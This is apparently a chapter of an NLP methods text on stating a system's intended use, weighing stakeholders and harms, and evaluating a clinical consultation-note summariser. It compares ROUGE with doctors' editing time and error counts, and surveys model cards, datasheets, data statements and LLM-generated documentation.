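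Authors also tend to leave out the work of supervising the system, and Liu and colleagues add that they do not consider when people are able to supervise or who is well placed to do it. For the consultation system, the basic calculation is:

> time saved = time to write a note − (time to read the draft + time to check it + time to correct it)

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to write a note. If she reads the draft in one minute, checks the medicines, doses and allergies in two and makes corrections in one, she saves one minute. If she has to check the draft against the whole transcript, and this takes four minutes instead of two, she loses a minute on every patient. The team can reduce the checking time by linking each line of the draft to the matching part of the transcript. It should not assume that doctors will skip the check, because the check protects patients when the draft leaves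 out an allergy.

### Gains and losses in the consultation paper

With these points in mind, the team can draw up a table:

| Stakeholder | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the team could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Spends less time on notes | Spends longer checking than writing, or takes the blame for an error in a draft | Time per note with and without the system |
| Patient | Has a doctor who types less and listens more | Receives the wrong drug because a draft omits an allergy | Omitted allergies, before and after the doctor's check |
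| Patient with an accent that speech recognition handles badly | The same as other patients, if the system works | Has more errors in the record | Error rates for each accent |
| Relative who comes up in the conversation | Probably none | Has private details stored in someone else's record | Drafts with details about relatives that the patient's care does not require |
| Practice | Can offer more appointments | Pays for a system that saves no time | Total cost, including checking |
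| Hospital specialist | Gets clearer notes | Relies on an error and cannot trace its source | Specialists' decisions based on edited drafts and on ordinary notes |
| Actors and typists | Earn money from the project | See their work reused in ways they did not agree to | What the consent forms and contracts allow |
| Medical typist | May move to checking drafts | Loses work | Staffing plans at practices that want the system |

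The team has not shown that any of these possible effects will happen. Some cells may stay nearly empty. The relative, for example, gains almost nothing, and showing that is more honest than inventing a benefit.

The whole table would fit in an appendix. In the introduction, the team can describe the most serious entries and explain whom it consulted:

> Doctors will save time only if checking a draft takes less time than writing a note. If a draft omits an allergy and the doctor does not notice the omission, the patient may receive a harmful drug. Errors may be more common for patients whose accents speech-recognition software handles badly. Four family doctors commented on an early version, and at their request we gave allergies a separate line. They also asked for links to the transcript, which we have not built. We did not consult patients.

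The last three sentences are brief, but they show which group influenced the design, how it did so and which group had no say.

### Tools that suggest stakeholders and harms

A team can also ask a language model to suggest affected people and harms that the team has missed. Researchers have built several tools for this, and the studies of AHA! and Farsight show most clearly what such tools can do.

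With AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues designed, a user describes a situation in which an organisation might use an AI system and lists ways the system could go wrong. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests stakeholders. AHA! then writes a short scenario for every combination of stakeholder and failure, such as one that asks the reader to imagine being an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. Crowdworkers and GPT-3 complete each scenario by describing what harm might follow.

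The consultation system might leave out something the patient said or add something nobody said. Considering how each failure affects each stakeholder reveals different harms. A hospital specialist may repeat a test if the draft omits its result, and an insurer may refuse the patient cover if the draft adds an illness.

Buçinca and colleagues tried AHA! on five situations, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis. They collected 4,113 descriptions of harm from 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3. The crowdworkers and the model produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, and together they produced a wider range than either did alone. Wrongly accepting someone also led to different harms from wrongly rejecting them.

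The team's early trials give a reason to state the intended use first. When a scenario left out what would happen to the system's output, both the crowdworkers and GPT-3 tended to invent bad uses for the system instead of describing the consequences of its errors. The team fixed this by adding the missing step, for example that the system "will notify the employee's manager" when it detects toxic language in an email.

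Nine responsible AI professionals then reviewed the results. They found stakeholders and harms they believed they would have missed. But they disagreed about whether people should use AHA! at the start or only after making their own list, and they warned that it could replace the problem of thinking up harms with that of reading through them. The five situations had over 800 descriptions each on average, so the reading is a serious drawback. All five also involved yes-or-no decisions, which can go wrong in fewer ways than a summary can.

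In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether a tool can improve people's own ability to foresee harm. The tool appears beside the window where someone writes prompts for a language model. It shows news stories about similar systems that caused trouble, and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that the person can edit.

The 42 participants worked at Google. Each first spent ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects toxic language, using either Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide. Finally, they spent ten minutes listing harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than at the start, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. The average hardly changed for people who had used the guide (−0.14), so practice alone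 probably does not explain the improvement.

The study provides much less information about whether the additional harms were worth listing. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe the harms were. Their average agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Wang and colleagues report that the average ratings stayed the same after people used the tools, but ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a change in either direction. They acknowledge that the raters did not include relevant specialists or people whom the systems might harm. The final test took place in the same session, so the study did not measure how long the improvement lasts.

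*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in a model's training data may affect the harms it suggests. Some tools therefore start from recorded events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. It contrasts BLIP with ExploreGen, which generates possible uses and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories.

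Another obstacle is that many developers never look for harms. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people while designing Farsight, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing instructions for a model. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about reaching such people through memorable stories.

Newer tools also try to make the suggestions more specific. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that adds risks to a shared online whiteboard. They tell the model to avoid phrases like "Creates bias in the system" and offer "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a better example. The better version specifies a behaviour and indicates whom it affects. But each risk must be under ten words, which leaves little room for the consequence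 or why it is harmful. Someone still has to add both to make the risk as clear as a good bias statement.

The consultation team would probably get the most from such a tool by first writing down the intended use and its own list of stakeholders, then using the tool to look for gaps. The team could discard suggestions that do not fit the setting and take the rest to doctors and patients. One suggestion might be that patients will say less if they know a machine is processing the conversation, but the team would have to ask patients to find out.

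## Checking that the evaluation fits the stated use

The consultation team wants its system to reduce the time doctors spend writing notes, and it relies on those doctors to catch errors in the drafts. Its evaluation therefore has to measure at least how long a doctor takes to turn a draft into a finished note and how many serious errors remain in that note. If the system wrote letters to patients, the team would instead have to find out whether patients understood them.

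NLP researchers have four main ways to evaluate a system:

| Evaluation | What the consultation team would do | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test set (a fixed collection of examples) | Have a program compare the drafts with notes that doctors wrote | Whether the differences matter to a doctor or patient |
| Rating of text quality | Ask doctors to grade the drafts or mark errors in them | Whether the drafts help anyone work faster or more safely |
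| Task-based evaluation | Time doctors while they edit drafts of recorded consultations, then check the finished notes | Whether doctors would work the same way in a busy practice |
| Measured effect in deployment | Compare time and errors in real practices with and without the system | Whether other practices would get the same result |

The lower rows are closer to real use, but a deployment study can still measure the wrong thing. If the team recorded only the time doctors spent on notes, it could report success while errors accumulated in the records.

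### What summarisation researchers measure

ROUGE can count the single words and short sequences of words that a summary shares with its reference. Scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

Liu and colleagues found that about 90% of the 224 papers proposing summarisation systems use ROUGE or similar word-overlap metrics. About 22% of all 333 papers use nothing else. They also recorded which qualities the authors discuss:

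| Quality | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Covers the important information without repetition | 41% |
| Reads well | 39% |
| Agrees with the source text | 28% |
| Is useful to someone, or free of social bias | Rarely, if ever |

These figures count mentions, so they do not show how carefully anyone tested each quality. Most papers (194, or 58%) mention human annotators, but the coders noted problems with the human evaluation in 47 of them. Of those 47 papers, 22 gave too little information about who the evaluators were. This is a serious gap for a consultation summary, because a student can judge whether a note reads well but may not notice a dangerous dose.

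### How well ROUGE predicts a doctor's work

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on almost exactly the consultation team's task. Five family doctors listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each. Summarisation models had generated four of the notes, and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth. The evaluators did not know that one note came from a person.

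| Average per note | Generated | Written by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read and correct | 136 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Omissions | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Moramarco and colleagues then correlated 18 automatic metrics with these results. The correlation is 1 if a metric ranks the notes in the same order as the doctors' results and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With the original doctor's note as the reference, the seven versions of ROUGE scored between 0.33 and 0.41 for editing time. The number of sentences in a note also scored 0.41, so no version of ROUGE predicted editing time better than the note's length did.

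ROUGE did much better, up to 0.65, when the reference was the corrected version of the same note. But a doctor has to produce that version, and the team could measure the editing time directly instead.

The study also compared the metrics with the number of errors, where ROUGE often did better. This comparison gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing detail about someone's job. The doctors had marked which errors were critical, but Moramarco and colleagues did not report whether any metric could pick those out.

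The doctors' judgements also varied. Agreement was 0.54 for editing time and incorrect statements and only 0.37 for omissions, partly because some doctors record far more detail than others. When a senior clinician reviewed the supposed errors in one human-written note, he found that they were conclusions the doctor had drawn from what the patient said. A team that counts errors therefore has to decide in advance whether to allow such conclusions.

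### One ROUGE score, two outcomes

Suppose the consultation team tries its system in 100 consultations, and 8 of the drafts contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy. Doctors who review the drafts catch 6 of these errors, leaving 2 in the records instead of the 8 that would remain without review. As in the earlier calculation, a doctor needs five minutes to write a note, or four to read, check and correct a draft.

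| | Doctors review the drafts | Nobody reviews the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's time per note | 4 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Time saved per note | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Time saved in 100 consultations | 100 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Serious errors left in the records | 2 | 8 |
| ROUGE score of the drafts | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The ROUGE score is the same in both columns because the team calculates it from the drafts, before anyone has decided whether to review them.

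Scoring the finished notes instead would hardly help. Suppose each reference note has 200 words, and the score is the share of those words that also appear in the system's note. Suppose also that each of the six corrections restores three missing words, such as "allergic to penicillin", and the doctors change nothing else. Each corrected note's score then rises by 0.015, and the average over 100 notes rises by less than 0.001, which most readers would regard as no difference.

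Skipping the review saves another 400 minutes and leaves six more serious errors, or one for every 67 minutes saved. A practice needs to know both the time saved and the errors added to decide whether doctors may skip it. It also needs to know how many serious errors doctors make when they write notes themselves. If that number is 4 in 100, the reviewed drafts are an improvement, but if it is 1 in 100, they save time but add serious errors to patients' notes.

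A hundred consultations are too few to show whether review makes the system safe. If 2 errors remain in 100 notes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The team should report the counts alongside any claim about safety.

The constructed numbers are close to real ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at a Californian health system to check notes that an *AI scribe* had drafted from their own consultations. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a visit and writes a draft of the note. Of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. This may be an underestimate, because the doctors could report only the errors they noticed.

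Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors left 14.9% of them unchanged. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, so the figure does not show how many doctors skipped the review.

Human checking removes many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on medical scribing tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech-recognition notes. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reader has to notice what is missing. The consultation team should therefore count omissions separately from false statements.

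### What happens when doctors use the drafts

Editing time is a sensible first metric. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) recommends it because it is easy to measure and because few doctors have reason to adopt a system if correcting its notes takes longer than writing their own. The study found that editing was faster than writing, but possibly more mentally demanding.

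*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports several kinds of evaluation of the same notes. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing drafts from a language model. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Some of this saving may come from familiarity, since the doctors had only an hour's break before working on the same cases again.

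Three other doctors rated the notes without knowing how each was produced. On average, they rated the unedited drafts highest for correctness, at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for the edited notes and 4.20 for the handwritten ones. Yet one of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors removed this error, but the least experienced left it in. The average rating can be high even when a note contains an invented treatment, so the team needs to list such errors individually.

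The savings in ordinary practice tend to be smaller. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. One product reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while the other made no clear difference. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the trial does not prove that one product is better than the other. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and a laboratory test in which every note began with a draft would not reveal this.

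Asking doctors how much time they save is not a good substitute for measuring it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours per week outside clinic hours, but computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. The two figures cover slightly different groups and activities, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

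Whether a result counts as a success depends on the stated goal. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, in which observers timed family doctors, found that a scribe saved 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation but did not shorten the consultation. This supports a claim that the scribe reduces time spent on notes, but not that it lets doctors see patients faster.

The same problem arises with a promise that doctors will go home earlier. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who had adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who had not, across five American health systems. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care and held about half an extra visit a week, but their work outside scheduled hours did not clearly fall. Most of them had chosen to adopt the scribe,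 so part of the difference could reflect who volunteered.

### How rarely researchers measure real effects

Medical journals published most of these deployment studies. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) checks how common they are in NLP by searching the ACL Anthology for papers that measure how a deployed system changes something its users care about, such as sales, working time or health.

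Reiter looked for papers that gave figures from a deployed system. He began with the 122 papers in the industry track of a large 2024 conference, where such papers seemed most likely, and found ten. These helped him choose search terms, including "deployed", "A/B test" and "clinical trial", for the titles and abstracts of all 105,850 papers then in the Anthology. The search returned 537 papers, of which 41 gave such figures. Four industry papers that the search had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the Anthology.

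Since the terms had missed four of the ten known papers, the real share must be higher. Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, so even his upper figure is only one paper in 500. Correcting only for the missed papers gives about 0.065%, so his 0.1% includes some further allowance, and ten papers are a small sample on which to base any correction.

The Anthology includes theoretical papers and others that have nothing to deploy, so this figure is not a failure rate. Of the 45 papers, only 14 devote at least half a page and one table or figure to the real-world results. One team described a test-set evaluation in detail, then spent only a few sentences on a live trial that had reduced delivery defects by 8.79%.

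Reiter gives examples of four methods:

| Method | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 2,553 smokers received advice tailored by a program, a standard letter or a thank-you note | The tailored letters did not help more people quit |
| A/B test (visitors to a website see one of two versions at random) | 88,106 shoppers saw reviews translated by a general or a customised system | The purchase rate was 8.7% higher with the customised system |
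| Before-and-after study | 20 clinicians wrote consultation notes by hand, then edited drafts over seven months | Editing was 9% faster, with slightly fewer mistakes |
| Observational study (no comparison group) | Credit officers received 3,500 news alerts about borrowers | 23% of the alerts contained new information |

The smoking trial, which Reiter helped run, is a good argument for such studies. The standard letter had the highest quitting rate, even though tailored advice sounds more persuasive. The difference could be due to chance, but no comparison of the letters' wording would have revealed it.

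An observational study is easier to run but harder to interpret. Reiter's *Examples of evaluating real-world impact* describes one team's report that its system had identified 6,360 patients with Covid from their medical notes. Without a comparison, readers cannot tell how many of them doctors would have found anyway.

The before-and-after study, from Moramarco's doctoral thesis, closely matches the consultation team's stated use. Reiter warns that a 9% saving may not cover the cost of the tool.

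A more applied area of research gives a higher figure, but the same steep drop. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, the review of 421 studies that analyse students' comments on their teachers, places each study at the highest level it reached:

| Level | What the study does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offers nothing that someone could act on | 62 (14.7%) |
| 1 | Claims to be useful without demonstrating it | 101 (24.0%) |
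| 2 | Shows output that someone could use | 209 (49.6%) |
| 3 | Has intended users evaluate the output | 7 (1.7%) |
| 4 | Uses or pilots the system in a real institution | 25 (5.9%) |
| 5 | Measures an effect on decisions, teaching or outcomes | 17 (4.0%) |

Some of the 49 studies (11.6%) at level 3 or above may not have asked users for their opinion, because a pilot counts as level 4 even if it didn't ask them. The 4.0% at the top level is far more than Reiter's 0.1%, but this review covers only applications with obvious users, whereas Reiter counted the whole Anthology.

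Language models did most of the coding for this review, and people checked selected cases. In a check of 113 studies, a person and the automatic process agreed fairly well on which ones reached level 3 (kappa = 0.72). The reviewers could not obtain the full text of about a third of the candidate papers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size would probably not explain the sharp drop after level 2.

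### When a user study is too much to ask

Many researchers would object, with some reason, that user studies are slow and expensive and that early work is not ready for them. Moramarco and colleagues needed about 30 hours from each of five doctors over eight weeks, and paid them the standard rate for family doctors. A deployment study takes longer and needs a partner willing to use the system, and the model may be out of date by the end. Reiter suspects that the 9% saving was small partly because the system used older technology, and he points to *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, where a newer tool reduced writing time by 20%.

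Reiter does not expect theoretical, speculative or unfinished work to include an impact evaluation. It would be wrong to try an unsafe prototype on real patients just to complete a paper. Test sets let a team compare dozens of versions in an afternoon, and Reiter credits them with much of the progress in speech recognition and machine translation.

These are much stronger objections to deployment than to a small task-based test. Song and colleagues used six doctors and 50 past cases, without affecting anyone's care. Checking drafts for serious errors can be even quicker. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form for each note. Small tests will miss rare errors, but they can show early that a system creates more work than it saves.

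A team that cannot run even a small test can still publish, provided it limits its claims to what it measured:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| ROUGE scores | The drafts share more words with doctors' notes than an earlier system's drafts do |
| Doctors' error counts | 8 of 100 drafts contained a serious error |
| Timed editing and a check of the finished notes | Doctors in the test saved a minute per note, and 2 of 100 notes still contained a serious error |
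| Measurements in practices with and without the system | Doctors in these practices spent less time on notes |

None of the first three rows supports the sentence "our system reduces doctors' workload", which describes an effect in real practices. Even the fourth supports it only if the doctors' other work did not increase. With only the first two kinds of evidence, the consultation team could write:

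> Our drafts score higher on ROUGE than an earlier system's. Doctors checked 100 draft notes from consultations with actors and found a serious error in 8 of them. We do not know how many of these errors a doctor would catch while editing, or whether editing a draft is faster than writing a note. Practices should not rely on the system until someone has tested both.

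## Model cards, datasheets and data statements

The consultation team's paper now states the intended use, domain, stakeholders and evidence, but someone who downloads the model may never read the paper. Authors can put the same information in a document released with the model or dataset. A *model card* describes a trained model, a *datasheet* describes a dataset, and a *data statement* describes a language dataset and the people who wrote, spoke or annotated it.

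Researchers proposed model cards, datasheets and data statements in 2018, and each has a precedent in another field. Datasheets are based on the documents that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Model cards resemble a reporting guideline from medicine, and data statements follow the way psychologists and medical researchers describe study participants.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every trained model. The card has nine sections, and the one on intended use has three fields:

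| Field | What developers should write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | The tasks they had in mind, however broad or narrow | Recognising plants worldwide, or only in the Pacific Northwest |
| Primary intended users | The kind of people they built it for | Hobbyists or businesses |
| Out-of-scope uses | Contexts where people might wrongly apply the model, and technology they might confuse it with | Texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) |

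The third field imitates warning labels on food and toys. Developers can also use it to recommend a more suitable model.

A model card has no separate field for the intended domain. Developers describe it partly under "factors", meaning the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect accuracy, and partly under the test data, so a reader who looks only at the intended use may miss it. Possible harms belong under "ethical considerations", where developers should identify who might be harmed, how likely the harms are and how serious. If developers cannot work this out, Mitchell and colleagues want them to write that they considered the question and do not know.

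One of the two example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The card's intended uses are supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters. It rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. The 2019 hate-speech paper left open whether moderation should be automatic.

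The example also has weaknesses. The two uses are only samples of "a wide range of use cases", so a reader cannot tell where the range ends. The card does not state which languages the classifier is for. The tests do not match the uses very well. The developers measured how well the classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences, which they made by inserting words such as "gay" into artificial templates. The first version did badly on several of these words, and a later version did much better. These results are valuable evidence about unfair treatment, but they do not show whether moderators make better decisions with the scores.

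The other example, a program that detects smiles in photographs, has a better out-of-scope entry because it includes a reason. The program is unsuitable for detecting emotions, since the people who labelled the photographs judged how faces looked, not how people felt. A reader who knows the reason can apply it to cases the developers did not list, such as judging whether a customer is satisfied.

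### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, wrote questions for every stage of a dataset's life, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. Under "motivation", the creators explain the dataset's purpose, including any specific task or gap they had in mind, and name whoever paid for it. Under "uses", they answer five more questions:

- Has anyone already used the dataset, and for what?
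- Is there a list of papers or systems that use it?
- What other tasks could it serve?
- Could anything about its contents or collection cause harm in later uses, and what could users do about it?
- For which tasks should nobody use it?

The fourth question is the hardest because the creators have to link a fact about the data to a consequence. For the 2019 hate-speech tweets, they could write that annotators often disagreed, so a platform that deleted posts based on these labels would remove some that many people find harmless.

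Gebru and colleagues tried early versions of their datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on the relevant stages of the work. They also added the section on uses and reworded yes-or-no questions.

However, none of the questions covers who should use the dataset. The creators of the hate-speech dataset could complete the form without deciding whether the data is for platforms, moderators or sociologists. They can add this under "Any other comments?", which ends every section, but they have to think of it themselves.

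### Data statements

A datasheet can describe photographs, measurements or text, but *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) introduces a form specifically for language data. In a data statement, authors describe the language variety, the speakers, the annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the genre and topic. They also give a *curation rationale*, which explains which texts they chose and why. Together, these fields cover most of the meanings of "domain" that authors need to separate.

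The first version was weaker on use, because authors could explain why they selected certain texts without stating what the dataset was for. Later versions have more elements:

| Version | Number of elements | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 9 | Curation rationale covers the choice of texts |
| 2 (2021) | 15 | Adds a summary and a section on limitations |
| 3 (2024) | 17 | Curation rationale includes the intended purpose and the task or research question |

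In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe developing the second version of their form. They held a three-day online workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote statements for 29 datasets, and then compared the form with datasheets to find gaps. At the workshop, one participant interviewed another about the dataset while drafting. McMillan-Major and colleagues found that an outsider's questions produced about the right amount of detail. The method should also work well for intended use, because an outsider is likely to ask who the dataset is for if the authors forget to say.

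In *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, which covers the third version of the form, McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) recommend writing a first draft before collecting any data and stating explicitly when information is unavailable. The data statement in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) shows why the second recommendation is hard to follow. It states that the speakers cannot be described because the original sources lack this information, which is honest and helpful. The next sentence states that all the speakers are native speakers, without explaining how this is known.

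A data statement also has a short form of 60 to 100 words. Researchers who use somebody else's dataset can include the short form in their own papers, so readers who never see the original are more likely to learn the limits of the data.

### Choosing a form

The choice depends on what the authors release:

| Release | Form | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Model card | The intended and actual domains, next to the intended use |
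| Text or speech dataset | Data statement | Intended users, and the datasheet's questions about harmful and unsuitable uses |
| Other dataset | Datasheet | Intended users |
| Metric | The three use fields from a model card | The kinds of text on which people have checked its scores |

The consultation team needs a model card for its summariser and a data statement for its 600 recorded consultations. Even if the team keeps the recordings private, it can publish the data statement, as McMillan-Major and Bender recommend for health data.

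A team that has stated the intended use and domain in the paper's introduction can copy most of the text for these documents from there. Authors complete a separate form, the Responsible NLP Checklist, when they submit a paper.

### How completely people fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count of model cards. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card. (The paper gives this as 44.2%, but these counts work out to 42.8%.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

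The cards' content was mostly technical. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards but one on limitations in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most popular cards, 39% had a limitations section. Hugging Face's own user research had found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

Three other studies add to this baseline. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and classed each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a small sample of cards for popular models. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face.

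| Study | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A section on limitations | 17% of 32,111 model cards |
| | Warnings about misuse or unsuitable uses | 8% of the cards' completed sections on uses |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Out-of-scope uses, detailed or only mentioned | About 60% of 100 model cards |
| Wu and colleagues | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% (12) of 18 popular model cards |
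| Yang and colleagues | Every section that Hugging Face suggests | 86% of the 100 most downloaded dataset cards, 8% of those with no downloads |

The studies in the first four rows counted different things in different samples, so the increase from 8% or 17% to 60% or more does not necessarily show progress. Liang and colleagues included thousands of obscure models. Mamirov and colleagues chose cards from a range of model types and sizes but do not explain how they selected them.

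Wu and colleagues drew their cards from the most popular tenth of nearly 67,000 models. The sampled cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, compared with 450 to 480 for popular models in general. Because the sample had only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%. A card counted if it covered any one of the four topics, so some of the 12 may describe limitations without mentioning an intended use.

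Keyword searches of this kind can also miss information. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers put usage information under 97 different headings. A search will miss a warning under an unusual heading, and a user in a hurry may miss it too.

### Filled fields and specific answers

A model card can include a section on uses without ruling out any use. Liang and colleagues found that 58.2% of completed uses sections describe what the model does, but only 8.1% mention improper or out-of-scope uses. One of their example descriptions, "a fine-tuned model for generating tweets related to Indian politics", gives the task and topic but not the user, who could be a satirist, a researcher testing detectors of fake accounts or somebody running such accounts.

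Dataset cards have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and limitations, received the smallest share of the text.

Few studies that count answers distinguish vague ones from specific ones. Mamirov and colleagues do so with a three-level scale, and report that cards often mention limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely describe them in depth. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scoring system for datasheets in which a clearly stated purpose gets 1 point, a vague one 0 and a missing one −1. This improves on recording only whether a purpose is stated, but two scorers may disagree about what is vague, as the coders did in the studies of fact-checking and hate-speech papers.

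A simple way to check a statement of intended use is to ask which plausible uses it excludes. "For summarising medical text" excludes almost nothing that a hospital might try, whereas "for drafting notes that a family doctor will edit" excludes letters to patients, insurance decisions and unreviewed records.

### Cards that a language model writes

Many developers leave these fields empty because writing documentation takes time. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested whether a language model could do it for them. They built two tools:

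- *MCTidy* takes an existing card and sorts its text under standard headings.
- *MCGenie* writes a new card from a model's files and any associated paper. Its instructions are to cite a source for every piece of information, and to write "Insufficient information" where the sources are not enough.

The team tested both on 48 models from Hugging Face. All had popular, detailed cards of at least 1,000 words, and the team removed these before MCGenie wrote its own versions. It then counted the empty fields:

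| Field | Empty in the original cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0 | 0 |
| Intended users | 14 (29%) | 13 (27%) |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 (40%) | 16 (33%) |

The middle column covers some of the best cards on the site, yet nearly a third of them do not identify any users, and two fifths do not name any use to avoid. Automatically generated cards omit this information about as often. The totals do not show which cards had gaps, so the 13 generated cards that lack users may not describe the same models as the 14 original cards that lack them.

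The generated cards were mostly accurate on other matters. A panel of language models checked them against the source files and found no errors in 26 of the 48 and usually only one faulty section in each of the others. The team did not check these results by hand. About 23% of the errors were claims that went beyond the sources, such as a language specialisation that MCGenie inferred from a model's name.

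MCTidy was only supposed to move text, but it added or misread information about intended users in 15 of the 48 cards. In nearly all of these, it extended the list of users, for example to "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators", when the original card mentioned only some of these groups or none. Toma and colleagues describe such additions as vague, easy to spot and of minimal risk. That is probably true for a developer who reviews the card, but someone who downloads the model cannot tell that MCTidy added educators, and might take the list as a sign that the model is ready for schools.

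A language model can find an intended use that the developers stated elsewhere, or suggest uses that seem to suit the model being documented. But if the developers never stated an intended use, the files can't show whether a suggestion is right, and only the developers can settle it. Technical facts can be checked against the files. For one speech-recognition model, MCGenie copied a figure of 80 audio channels from the paper, while the settings file gave 128, and anyone can resolve the discrepancy by checking the settings file for the released version.

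Research papers were the most important source for MCGenie. When the team withheld different kinds of files, removing papers changed the generated model cards most. If a paper doesn't state the intended user, the model card will therefore probably omit this information too, or include a guess.

People who document somebody else's work face the same limit. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The cards evidently helped, as weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. But if a card included a use that the developers had not stated or approved, that use was the employee's own judgement.

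Both Gebru and colleagues and McMillan-Major and colleagues oppose automating their forms, because they want filling them in to make people think about their data. The objection is stronger for intended use than for a licence or a file size. A tool could sensibly draft the technical fields and prompt the authors for uses and users. If they cannot answer, entering "not stated" is safer than entering a plausible list.

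### Whether anyone has to follow a card

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommend outside audits as well. A card does not by itself oblige users to stay within the intended use. Developers who want to forbid a use have to put the restriction in the licence or in the terms of a service they control.

OpenAI released the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022. In the model card, OpenAI warns that Whisper may produce text that nobody spoke, and recommends against using it in "high-risk domains", where inaccurate transcripts could have serious consequences. But OpenAI published the model under the MIT licence, which does not prohibit such uses.

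In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported on medical use of Whisper in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool built on Whisper by the company Nabla, and it had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and required clinicians to approve the notes, but it deleted the original recordings for data safety, so doctors could not check a doubtful sentence against the audio.

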